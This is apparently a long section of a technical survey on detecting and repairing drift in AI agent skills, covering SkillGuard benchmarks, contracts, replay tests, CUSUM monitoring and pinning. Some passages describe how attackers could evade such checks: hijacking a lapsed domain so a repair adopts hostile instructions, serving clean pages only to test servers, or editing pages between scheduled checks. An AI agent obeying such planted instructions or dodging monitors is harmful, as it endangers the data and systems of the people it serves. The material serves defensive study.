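Fan and colleagues built a benchmark called DriftBench with 880 test pairs, each made up of a skill and a possible change:

- In 174 pairs, Qwen3.6-Plus invented a change that would break an assumption in one of 49 skills. A second model checked the inventions, and the researchers settled disputes with evidence from package registries.
- In 107 pairs, the change really happened, according to public registries and changelogs.
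- The other 599 pairs are controls in which the skill's assumptions still hold. In 49 of them nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting changed, and in 250 a value changed without affecting what the skill relies on.

People also checked a random fifth of the pairs, 176 in all. They corrected details in 14 but didn't change any verdict on whether the skill had drifted.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate (the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags) at 0.6%. Its recall, the share of real drifts that it caught, depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.6-Plus caught 76%, DeepSeek-R1 62%, DeepSeek-V3.2 57%, GLM-5.1 54% and Qwen3-235B-A22B only 24%. Fan and colleagues compared the best of these results with simpler methods:

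| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning declared dependencies for new versions | 11% | 10% |
| Searching the skill for old values | 30% | 0% |
| Probing every address and version, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Extracting contracts in a single pass with a language model | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |

Simulated canary runs caught every drift, but the simulation assumed that testers could run each skill in a complete environment.

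The 40% and zero figures probably come from different test sets, so the contrast between them is less clear-cut than it looks. The probes' published precision and recall imply a test with about two drifted cases for every control, while DriftBench has more than two controls for every drifted case. Two simpler methods also raised no false alarms, so SkillGuard's advantage over them is that it catches more drifted cases.

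The 76% figure seems to come from only 42 cases, since the breakdown by type adds up to 32 detections out of 42, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 88%. Qwen3.6-Plus also invented the artificial changes, which may have made them easier for it to catch, although the other Qwen model did worst. More importantly, SkillGuard received the old and new values in these tests, so the result measures how well it connects a known change to a skill, not how well it discovers changes.

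Fan and colleagues separately asked people to label 200 mentions as operational or incidental. About one in ten of the mentions that SkillGuard labeled operational were incidental, and it missed about one in six of the operational ones. Labeling an incidental mention as operational needn't cause a false alarm, because SkillGuard raises an alarm only if the value also changes. Missing an operational mention is more serious, because SkillGuard never tests it.

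Recall also depends on whether somebody anticipated the form an assumption takes. On its own, an earlier version of the pattern search that covered 7 families found 45% of the real-world drifts, and the later version, which covered 15, found 78%. In a small extra test with seven drifts outside the original categories, the original version of SkillGuard caught none and the improved version caught all seven.

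### The live study and the base rate

The most realistic test is the live study of 49 skills, in which SkillGuard had no list of changes to work from. Fan and colleagues judged in advance that 22 of the skills had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, so its precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 86%. It missed the other ten drifted skills, for a recall of 55%, and wrongly flagged two of the 27 skills that had not drifted, for a false-positive rate of 7%.

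A company can't assume that 86% of its own alarms would be right, because precision depends on how many skills have drifted. If p is the share that has drifted, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The table applies the live study's recall and false-positive rate to a collection of 1,000 skills.

| Share that has drifted | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed drifts | Precision |
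|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 245 | 41 | 205 | 86% |
| 20% | 109 | 59 | 91 | 65% |
| 5% | 27 | 70 | 23 | 28% |
| 1% | 5 | 73 | 5 | 7% |

If 5% of the skills have drifted, the company investigates 97 alarms to find 27 drifted skills, and another 23 go unnoticed. A well-maintained collection is likely to be nearer the bottom of the table, because a company that scans every week and repairs what it finds will have few newly drifted skills each time. However, the company could mark a harmless redirect as known after the first alarm, so the same false alarms needn't return every week.

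The later re-judging of the dbt and MLflow links weakens this calculation, because those were the two false alarms. If both were genuine drift, SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the remaining 25 skills, and its observed precision would be 100% at any base rate. But 25 skills are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 13%, at which precision would be about 19% in a collection where 5% of skills have drifted. The study therefore doesn't show whether most alarms in such a collection would be right.

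There are also reasons to doubt the re-judging. In their introduction, Fan and colleagues give a documentation redirect, which is close to the dbt case, as an example of a change that may be harmless. They also report rechecking only the two disputed alarms, not the 25 skills that SkillGuard had passed. Some of those skills might also have had broken links, and under the same standard each of them would have counted as a miss.

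### Using a failed contract to repair the skill

A failed contract shows what has changed and where the skill relies on it. To repair the skill, the language model receives the skill, the failed record, the old and new values if SkillGuard has them, and advice for that type of change. The model writes two corrected versions, and SkillGuard accepts the first one that contains every new value and none of the old ones.

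Given the failed contracts, the model succeeded in 25 of 32 cases (78%). When Fan and colleagues told it only that the skill was stale, it succeeded in 2 of 20 (10%). With a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 12 of 20, and the difference between that rate and the rate with failed contracts could be due to chance. Three rounds of self-correction succeeded in 16 of 20 but used nearly twice as many tokens. The model benefits from knowing what changed, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs this information in the form of a contract.

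The 32 cases match the number of drifts that SkillGuard had detected among the 42 in the breakdown by type. Measured against all 42, it repaired 60%. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Type of drift | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL change | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version bump | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| API migration | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dependency update | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration change | 9 | 6 | 5 |
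| Deprecation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Authentication change | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema change | 5 | 3 | 2 |

SkillGuard did best when a repair meant replacing one value with another. A change in authentication often requires a new procedure, such as requesting a temporary token instead of sending a stored password. Schemas are hard to detect because skills often describe them in prose or sample output, and repairing them may mean changing several fields together. The table has only three to nine cases per type, too few to measure these difficulties but enough to suggest where they lie. In the separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard detected 8 of 11 drifted skills and repaired only 3.

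Knowing where to look may not be enough. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, the best model's F1 score on the hardest releases was only 62.3%, even when the model was told which files were affected. That task involves a whole release rather than one failed contract, so it doesn't directly test SkillGuard's method.

A repair can also make a skill more dangerous. Suppose the company behind the cleanup guide lets its domain lapse, and the new owner redirects the old address to a page of hostile instructions. SkillGuard could report a URL change and take the redirect's destination as the new value. The model would then replace the old address in SKILL.md with the attacker's, and the repair would pass because the new value is present and the old one is gone. Fan and colleagues recommend that people review repairs before using them in production. A repaired skill is a new version, so it needs approval anyway.

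### When every contract holds and the skill is unsafe

SkillGuard would miss two of the changes from earlier sections because neither alters a listed value. If somebody rewrites the cleanup guide without moving it, GUIDE_URL still returns a page and the address contract holds, as it would have in the AIR experiment. If another team stores customer exports under "tmp-", the skill's prefix still matches the names of real buckets.

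Fan and colleagues present SkillGuard as a maintenance tool and don't claim that it would catch such changes. They acknowledge that it can miss assumptions that are implicit or that show only when a skill runs. SkillGuard is limited mostly by which assumptions it extracts. The assumption that a page still contains the approved text is as testable as the assumption that the page still exists, but the first isn't stated anywhere in release-cleanup.

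Tests of task completion can similarly miss safety problems. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. If every test involves a household that has already given consent, developers can delete the rule about consent without lowering the completion rate, because no test covers how the agent behaves without it. *SkillShift-Bench* changes the environment but keeps the goal, the important objects and the criteria for success equivalent across versions of a website. This fairly tests whether a skill still works, but it excludes cases like the customer exports, where the contents of the buckets have changed and deleting them should no longer count as success.

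Four kinds of contract would cover more of what safety depends on:

| Kind of contract | Example for release-cleanup | What it would catch | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The guide has the same text as at approval | Any rewriting of the guide | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Ownership | The same company controls the guide's address, and the same people publish the package | A takeover of a lapsed domain or abandoned account | Partly, from registration and account records |
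| Meaning | Buckets that begin with "tmp-" hold only files nobody needs | Customer exports under the old prefix | Only through indirect signs |
| Permitted effects | The agent deletes only buckets that the build program created | Deletion of anything else, whatever the cause | Yes, if the host or provider can see each action and its target |

### Content and ownership

A content contract is the easiest kind to automate. A program stores a hash of the approved guide, a short fingerprint calculated from its text, and compares it with a new hash at each check. Any edit changes the hash, so the contract fails for a corrected spelling mistake as well as for a hostile instruction. Pages with dates or rotating advertisements would fail constantly. Comparing only the main text avoids some of these false alarms. A language model could judge whether an edit matters, but it might make mistakes, and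 an attacker could write the edit to mislead it.

A content contract for a package can cover the exact files of a release. Release-cleanup installs whichever release is current, so its contract would fail with every new release until somebody inspected the new files. That is inconvenient, but it reflects how much the skill depends on the package's maintainers.

An ownership contract would raise fewer alarms, since pages change more often than owners do. A program could store the numerical ID that a code-hosting site assigns to an account, because the ID typically stays with the original account when somebody else takes its name. It could also watch a domain's registration record and the list of people allowed to publish a package. But these records all stay the same if an attacker steals a maintainer's password. Ownership can also change legitimately, for example when one company buys another,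 and then a person has to decide whether to trust the new owner.

### Meaning

A program can't directly test whether anybody needs a file, but it can check for signs that usually accompany disposable files: the build program created the bucket, nobody has read from it for 30 days, or it was created during the release. Several signs together are more reliable than a prefix alone, though the check would still miss a monthly report that last read the bucket 31 days ago. A person who knows how teams use the storage could also periodically confirm that the convention still holds, but between confirmations the company would be relying on people to remember and follow it.

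A system at the website company Wix shows that automatic checks on live data can work at scale. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a customer-service agent whose skills each have conditions under which they stop. For example, a skill for connecting a web domain stops if the user doesn't own the site. Before the model chooses a skill, a program checks the same conditions against the account's current data and hides any skill that would stop. Over about a month, the program removed 59.4% of roughly 1.75 million pairs of a message and a possible skill.

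To see whether hiding the skills affected the model's choices, the researchers replayed 1,000 conversations in which a relevant skill had failed its check, this time showing the model all ten skills in the study. The model chose a blocked skill in 78 of them. The replay didn't carry out the chosen actions, so it doesn't show whether any would have done harm.

The system guarantees only that a hidden skill would have stopped anyway, provided that the program and the skill use the same conditions and current data. Passing means only that a skill met none of the listed conditions. Ashkenazi and colleagues also warn of "backend-contract drift", in which the meaning, format or availability of a data field changes while the check on it stays the same. For example, a check that a bucket's name begins with "tmp-" would still pass after the exports arrived. A contract about meaning can therefore become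 unreliable when the signs it uses drift.

When a check can't run, for example because the provider's access logs are unavailable, the agent could stop or carry on as if nobody had read the buckets. Ashkenazi and colleagues leave that choice to the product's designers to make according to the risk. For a skill that deletes storage, stopping is usually better, because deleting scratch files can wait a day.

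Teams may discover a missing contract only when something goes wrong. *Skill-V* (2026), a system for agents that learn their own skills, compares each contract's result with the task's outcome. A contract that passes when the task fails may be too permissive, and one that fails when the task succeeds may be too strict. *Loop Engineering* (2026), on coding agents in production, describes a deployment service that accepted a request before the target system had changed. After that, checks on the running system's identity and health became mandatory.

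To work for safety, this approach needs a record of harm, because the deletion of the customer exports would count as a success unless somebody reported it. A company would do better to learn from near misses, such as a bucket that a colleague had to restore.

### Permitted effects

A permitted-effects contract limits what the agent may do, so nobody has to predict why it might attempt a harmful action. It would stop the agent from deleting live storage whether the cause was a hostile edit to the guide, a faulty release of the package or a mistake by the model.

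*SkillSentry* (2026) derives a "capability contract" from a skill's description, the user's input and the organisation's policy. The contract lists the resources, operations, targets and output that the task needs, and a skill's requests for wider permissions can't extend it. The system then compares runs with and without the skill in decoy environments to see whether the skill causes actions outside the contract. These tests run before deployment, so they can't detect a later change in a web page, but a host could keep enforcing the contract after deployment.

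*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a machine-checkable proof that a skill's observable side effects stay within the capabilities it declares. The proof comes with the skill, and the host checks it again at startup. Such a proof would be strong evidence that release-cleanup doesn't send email or change passwords. But if the declared capability is "delete storage buckets", it also covers deleting the customer exports. To exclude them, the declaration would have to specify which buckets the skill may delete, and it would then depend on a label, prefix or list whose meaning can change.

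A contract also needs something other than the model to enforce it. In *Loop Engineering*, each skill's contract specifies which tools the agent may use and what it may and may not change, but some of the prohibitions hold only if the agent obeys them. An agent can break such a rule by misreading it or by following instructions on a hostile page. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide to writing skills, recommends putting any requirement that must always hold in a hook (a check that the host runs automatically) instead of in the skill's instructions.

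### Later research and the cost of upkeep

Nobody appears to have replicated SkillGuard's results independently. *Repo2Skill-Evo* cites the tool but doesn't run it on its own releases. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and called for tools of this kind, which detect when a skill no longer fits its environment. They also proposed "execution contracts" that state the expected output, how to check it and what to do after a failure.

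Huang and colleagues found steps for verifying results in only 35.2% of skills, and instructions for recovering from failures in 49.6%. If a skill has no verification steps, a tool that extracts contracts from its text would have to guess what a good result looks like. The percentages are based on labels from a language model, which matched people's labels about 88% of the time.

The same study suggests it may be hard to tell whether a safety repair has worked. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on 876 edits that developers had made to improve security. On average, the number of serious warnings fell after only 13% of the edits. Some edits may have been ineffective, but the scanners may also have missed real improvements, so scanner results are weak evidence of whether an edit worked.

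Contracts also need maintenance. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that weak criteria give little assurance, while rigid ones may reject valid behaviour or take a lot of work to maintain. At SkillGuard's median of 22 records per skill, a company with 200 skills would have about 4,400 records, before adding contracts for safety. If trivial page edits make many of these records fail, reviewers may start to approve new versions without reading them, and they would then miss a hostile edit.

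A company could keep the number of tests manageable by focusing on assumptions whose failure could cause permanent harm. For the release-cleanup skill, that means testing which buckets the agent may delete before testing whether the documentation link has moved.

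## Re-running skills and watching what they do

Contracts can only test assumptions that a person or a program has listed. When an unlisted assumption fails, the failure may show up in the skill's behaviour. For example, if a new release of tmp-bucket-helper ignored the name filter, the package and every address would still pass their checks, but a trial run would delete buckets it should have kept. An organisation can look for such drift by running the skill again as a test, or by comparing its real runs with its earlier behaviour.

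Jiang and colleagues judged in February 2026 that skill systems largely lacked proactive drift detection. Their survey covers agent research published up to February 2025, plus one later benchmark. Researchers have since published regression tests, behavioural baselines and run-time contracts for agents. Most of this work is about detecting changes in the agent itself or within a single session, so it provides only indirect evidence about detecting changes in a skill's environment.

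### Replay tests and canary runs

A replay test runs a skill on a fixed set of tasks in a copy of its current environment. For release-cleanup, an engineer could create a test project with ten scratch buckets and five decoys, such as "customer-tmp-restore". The agent reads the live guide, installs the current package and cleans up. The test passes if the scratch buckets are gone, the decoys remain and the agent did nothing unexpected, such as contacting an unfamiliar server. The engineer doesn't have to predict whether a failure would come from the guide, the package or a changed default setting.

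A canary run takes place in the real environment, but with limited consequences. The engineer could have the host record each deletion command without carrying it out. If another team has stored customer exports under "tmp-", the record will include those buckets, which the test project would not contain. Somebody still has to recognise that the agent shouldn't have tried to delete them. Blocking the commands can also change the agent's behaviour, because the agent may stop or improvise when a bucket it tried to delete is still there.

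Agents can complete the same task in different ways, so a test that requires an exact sequence of commands would fail many sound runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a 2026 proposal for specifying what business agents should do, instead defines a class of acceptable outcomes. It also lets an agent satisfy its contract by declining a task or passing it to a person. A cleanup test could accept a run in which the agent asks about a suspicious bucket and leaves it alone.

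Both kinds of test can miss drift. A copy of the environment may leave out the thing that has changed, as the test project leaves out the customer exports. The engineer could add a "tmp-" bucket of invented customer records, but release-cleanup would fail that test on the first day because it deletes by name alone. An engineer who thought of this decoy would already have found the weakness. Copying all live storage into the test would not require the engineer to anticipate the problem, but it would be expensive and would create a second set of customer records to protect.

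An attacker who controls the guide can also try to recognise test requests, for example by their network address, and send the genuine text only to the company's test servers. Running tests from the same addresses and accounts as real work makes this harder. The attacker could still wait until a particular date to send the hostile page, or send it only occasionally.

### What a clean test result is worth

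If the risk of a run is r, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. The tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that release-cleanup meets the company's limit of one in a thousand.

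Far fewer runs are enough to notice a large change:

| Number of runs | Upper bound on the risk if all are clean | Chance of at least one unsafe run if the risk is 50% | The same chance if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | Just under 1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ten runs a week would therefore be reasonable for looking for drift that makes a skill unsafe half the time, but far too few to show that the skill meets a strict safety limit.

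The bound applies only to the tested environment. Three hundred runs in the same test project use the same guide, package and buckets, so they mostly measure how much the model's behaviour varies. If another team creates a bucket the next morning, the tester has no clean runs in the new environment. The bound also assumes that the test detects every unsafe run. If it misses half of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n.

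Re-running a skill can also miss harm that occurs only under rare conditions. Suppose release-cleanup does harm only when the company is preparing two releases at once, which is true of one request in 500. If the tester draws 300 requests at random, there is only a 45% chance that they include such a case. Repeating a fixed set of tasks doesn't help if the set lacks such a case, because every run will miss it.

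Regression tests address the easier question of whether a skill has become worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives these tests three possible results: pass, fail and inconclusive. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the pass rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, takes about 100 runs per task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing one task this way could cost $500 to $1,500. The short runs in the paper's experiments cost only about three cents each.

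A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this took 22 runs instead of 100. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the experiments only show how quickly the test can clear a sound agent. They don't show how quickly it detects one that has become worse.

Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints", lists of numbers that summarise features of each run such as the tools used and the structure of its steps. The fingerprints revealed changes in behaviour that the pass rate didn't. The detection rate for this method is 86% in the paper's main table but 79% in its text and a chart. A changed fingerprint may be harmless, for example if the agent has found a shorter way to do the same job.

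### Tests with frozen resources

A test can detect drift only if its environment can change. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably agents meet detailed requirements, using 842 tasks built from published skills. Each task runs in an isolated container with saved copies of the files it needs. The benchmark excludes skills that depend on private services and tasks that need a persistent outside service, so its scores will stay the same if a provider changes its interface.

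Freezing the environment makes it easier to measure the skill and the host. When two models score differently on the same frozen task, a web page that changed between the tests can't be the reason. A frozen test is also a good control for a live one. If release-cleanup still passes with the guide and package saved on the day of approval but fails with the current ones, a change in the environment is the likely cause. If it fails both tests, the host may have changed instead.

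*SkillForgeBench* contrasts its approach with that of LiveClawBench, which continuously refreshes its tasks against live services so that they can't have appeared in models' training data. A test for drift needs to keep its tasks fixed while the environment changes, because otherwise a lower score may just mean that the tasks have become harder.

On the frozen tasks, agents met requirements about the finished work far more often than requirements about the steps along the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 met all the process requirements on fewer than 3% of tasks. This matters for live tests too, because a replay test that examined only the remaining buckets could pass a run in which the agent skipped a safety check and got the right result by luck.

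Recorded runs can become outdated in the same way. AgentAssay saves money by analysing recordings instead of running the agent again. Recent recordings of real work can reveal drift, but a recording from the day a skill was approved cannot, because it contains only that day's pages and data.

### Comparing real runs with the skill's own record

Real runs supply actual requests, data and permissions, so testers don't have to invent them. A host can record which tools a skill calls, which servers it contacts, which files it touches and how often its steps fail. This record is the skill's behavioural baseline. For example, in its first 50 runs, release-cleanup might use four tools and contact two servers, with 2% of its calls failing. A later run that contacts a third server would stand out even if no contract mentions servers. Each skill should have its own baseline, because deleting a dozen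 buckets is normal for release-cleanup but alarming for a skill that suggests headlines.

Some products combine monitoring with testing. In *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes AgentTrust, a framework that uses synthetic tests and records of real runs to check whether agents keep to the capabilities they declare.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, combines a baseline with explicit rules. A contract in this scheme contains conditions that must hold before the agent starts, rules about its state and actions while it runs, and ways to recover from minor breaches. Bhardwaj then calculates a drift score at each step:

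drift = w₁ × (weighted share of rules broken) + w₂ × JSD(recent actions, reference actions).

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The reference actions come from a session in which the agent followed the rules.

A score based on frequencies can understate rare but serious actions. Suppose an agent starts uploading files for the first time, and uploads make up 5% of its actions while the rest keep their usual proportions. The JSD is then only about 0.025, even though a single upload could leak every access key. Checking uploads against a list of servers the skill has contacted before would catch the first upload to a new one.

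Neither a list nor a score shows when a familiar action has a new effect, such as when a skill deletes customer exports stored under the usual prefix. To detect that, the host would also have to record the same facts about each bucket that a contract about meaning would check.

An agent can also start reaching the same results in a different way. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons. The paper proposes monitoring the model's written reasoning for large shifts, but acknowledges that this reasoning is only a proxy for how the model actually decides.

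Bhardwaj tested the contracts on seven models acting as financial advisers, in 420 six-turn sessions, half of them with a contract. Bhardwaj reports that contracts exposed 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that would otherwise have gone unseen. However, the same evaluator found at most 0.30 violations per session in the sessions without a contract. If contracts only made existing violations visible, it should have found similar numbers in both groups. Either the agents with contracts broke more of the minor rules, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently.

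In longer sessions, the drift score rose in the second half but stayed below the alert level. Bhardwaj gives no scores for sessions without a contract, so the results don't show that the contracts limited the drift. The experiments covered changes in behaviour during a conversation and didn't test whether the score responds when a page or package changes.

A run-time contract can also help separate drift from a fault in the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the agent issues an excessive refund after receiving bad data, the environment has broken the assumption, but if the data was valid, the agent is at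 fault.

### Adding up small changes

Some drift makes each run slightly unusual without making any single run alarming. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds these small differences together. Let xₜ be a measurement from run t, such as the number of buckets deleted, and let m be its usual average. The running total is

Qₜ = max(0, Qₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k), with Q₀ = 0,

and the detector raises an alarm when Qₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. Because the total never falls below zero, a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise.

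Suppose release-cleanup usually deletes ten buckets per run, with a standard deviation of two. The company sets k to 1 and h to 8. Before the fourth run, another team starts storing a few exports under "tmp-":

| Run | Buckets deleted | Difference from 11 (m + k) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | +3 | 6 |
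| 7 | 12 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 13 | +2 | 9: alarm |

A rule that flagged only runs more than three standard deviations above the average (more than 16 buckets) would have missed the change. CUSUM catches it, but only after five runs have deleted customer data. CUSUM is therefore better suited to gradual or reversible harm than to a skill whose first mistake may do permanent damage.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The following figures use a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed measurements:

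| Threshold h | Average number of runs between false alarms | Average delay after a rise of two buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 120 | About 6 runs |
| 8 | About 340 | About 8 runs |
| 10 | About 940 | About 10 runs |

If a company ran each of its 200 skills weekly and monitored one such measurement per skill, a threshold of 8 would produce about 31 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 10 would cut that to about 11 but delay detection by two more runs. Monitoring several measurements per skill would multiply the false alarms.

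*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses CUSUM within single runs. A small program trained on healthy runs predicts features of the agent's next step, such as its text, the tool it calls and the time it takes. The detector then adds up unusually large prediction errors. Dubey tested it on nine collections of runs with real tools, inserting faults into some runs. Depending on the collection, it caught 48% to 100% of cases where the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of cases where it received the wrong document. A rewritten guide is more like a wrong document than a loop, so this kind of detector may offer little protection against hostile pages.

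Fixed checks did better than the statistical monitor in a direct comparison. A check that recalculated each run's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%. Neither setup produced a false alarm on 63 sound runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of sound runs. But like contracts, fixed checks work only where somebody can say in advance what a correct run must contain.

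Baselines also transfer poorly from one model to another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on a second, the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model restored most of its ability to tell good runs from bad. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a CUSUM rule developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 on the second model and 16 on the third, but also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting.

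A company that switches models therefore needs a new baseline, which will include any drift that has already happened. The same is true after an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which lists the tool environment as a possible source of drift, notes that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after a change. If the company rebuilds its baseline while release-cleanup is still deleting exports, the deletions will look normal from then on.

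Counts of deletions or failed calls are easier to work with than free text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic detection methods usually set their thresholds by assuming that the data's distribution under normal conditions is known or simple, which isn't practical for free text. However, a count may reveal little about whether the deleted files mattered.

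### When the monitoring tool is wrong

Monitoring tools rely on the environment too. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a machine is reachable by looking up its network address in a stored list. If somebody reassigns the addresses, the tool may contact a different machine and report that the intended one is reachable.

RIVA is a system for detecting configuration drift, in which cloud systems no longer match their written specification. One agent decides what to verify, and another devises and runs the checks. They must run K different checks on a property before reaching a conclusion about it. For example, with K = 2, they might read a program's log through the usual tool and also open the log file directly on the machine.

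Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with a single agent on tasks that involved detecting, locating and explaining faults in cloud systems. In some tests, they made one of the tools return nothing instead of the requested data. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly:

| System | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
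| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues say RIVA recovers accuracy from 27.3% to 50.0% when a tool is faulty, averaged over the two faulty conditions. But the faults had lowered the single agent's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so there was little to recover. Most of the gain appears even when every tool works. They attribute it mainly to dividing the work between two agents, but the same two agents did no better than one when K was 1, so requiring another check seems to have made the difference.

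Requiring three checks made the system useless. The test environment didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents searched until they ran out of steps. A company that wants two independent checks before each deletion should make sure both are possible. The results concern cloud configuration, not skills, and even the best version failed on about half the tasks.

Combining different checks is most useful if they fail for different reasons. If a replay test misses 20% of drifts and a baseline misses 30%, together they miss 6% only if their misses are independent. If the test contains no customer exports and the baseline registers only familiar deletions, both would miss the exports. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses a similar problem for groups of agents and seeks reliability guarantees that don't assume independence.

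### When to verify a skill again

Suppose a company checks a skill every L days and the environment changes at a random moment. If the next check catches the problem, the problem goes undetected for L/2 days on average and L days at most. With monthly checks, the average is about 15 days.

If each check has only a probability q of catching the problem, independently of the others, the average exposure is

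L(1/q − 1/2).

If a skill is checked monthly and each check has a 50% chance of catching a problem, the problem goes undetected for 45 days on average. This assumes that misses are independent, which often isn't true. If a test doesn't include the storage bucket or request that would reveal the harm, running it every day won't help.

A fixed schedule also helps an attacker, who could change a page just after one check and restore it just before the next. Checking at unpredictable times makes this riskier for the attacker. An organisation can also check a skill in response to particular events:

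| Trigger | Example for release-cleanup | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Run the replay test every month | Can catch changes that nobody noticed | Leaves the skill exposed between checks |
| Detected change | Run it when the guide or package changes | Puts effort where something has changed | Depends on watching the right things |
| Rise in privilege | Run it before the agent's key gains access to another project | Comes at a known moment, before any harm | Doesn't respond to new data or rewritten pages |
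| High-stakes use | Check the target before every deletion | Leaves very little time for an unnoticed change | Adds cost and delay to every use |

Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents from several suppliers, combines two of these triggers. According to Bernstein's *Adapter contracts*, the project tests whether each supplier's program still accepts the options that Bernstein passes to it. The tests run three times a day and whenever a developer proposes a change to the relevant code. A supplier's new release doesn't alter Bernstein's code, so catching it depends on the scheduled tests. If these are evenly spaced, the average exposure is four hours. Running a full set of agent tasks three times a day would cost much more than checking a list of options.

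A skill that gains privileges deserves a check even if it has behaved well for years, because it could do less damage during those years. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) lists permission escalation among the threats that arise after publication, referring to new versions of a skill that request more access. An administrator can also increase access while the skill stays unchanged, as when somebody allowed the cleanup agent to delete the finance team's buckets. The administrator knows which key is changing, so the company can identify the skills that use it and test them before granting the new access.

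A company rarely has time for hundreds of test runs before a high-stakes action, so a narrower check of that action is more practical. For release-cleanup, the host could enforce the permitted-effects contract and ask a person about any bucket that falls outside it. The full replay test could then run monthly and whenever the guide, the package or the agent's permissions change.

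## Pinning, permissions and expiry

Even a monthly replay test leaves release-cleanup unchecked for weeks at a time. Some measures work whether or not anybody notices a change. A company can freeze part of what a skill relies on, limit the damage a run can do, and give each approval an end date.

### What a pin holds in place

Pinning fixes a dependency to an exact version or exact content. For release-cleanup, the engineer could start by pinning the skill's own folder. If the host stores a hash of the approved files and loads only files that match it, an attacker or a careless colleague can't alter the instructions unnoticed.

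The package needs its own pin. Pinning it to release 2.3 keeps out new releases, but the company still relies on the registry to supply the same files under that number. OWASP therefore recommends pinning every package to a hash, including those that other packages require. The installation then fails if the registry supplies different files.

For the guide, the engineer can save a copy in the skill's folder. The copy then belongs to the skill, so any edit to it changes the folder's hash and requires a new approval. The instructions would now read:

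```
1. Read references/cleanup-guide.md and follow its steps.
2. Install tmp-bucket-helper with the version and hash
   listed in requirements.txt.
3. Delete every storage bucket whose name begins with "tmp-".
4. Stop when no such bucket is left.
```

These pins would defeat a switch like the one in the AIR experiment. But they don't change the third and fourth steps, which contain nothing to pin. If another team stores customer exports under "tmp-", the agent deletes them even though every hash matches.

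The folder hash shows only that the skill's files haven't changed since approval, which is true in every case of skill drift. The other two pins help because they keep parts of the environment fixed. Nobody can pin shared storage, which the skill is meant to change, or people's naming habits. Some cloud providers let customers request a dated version of a service's interface, but the provider decides when to retire that version.

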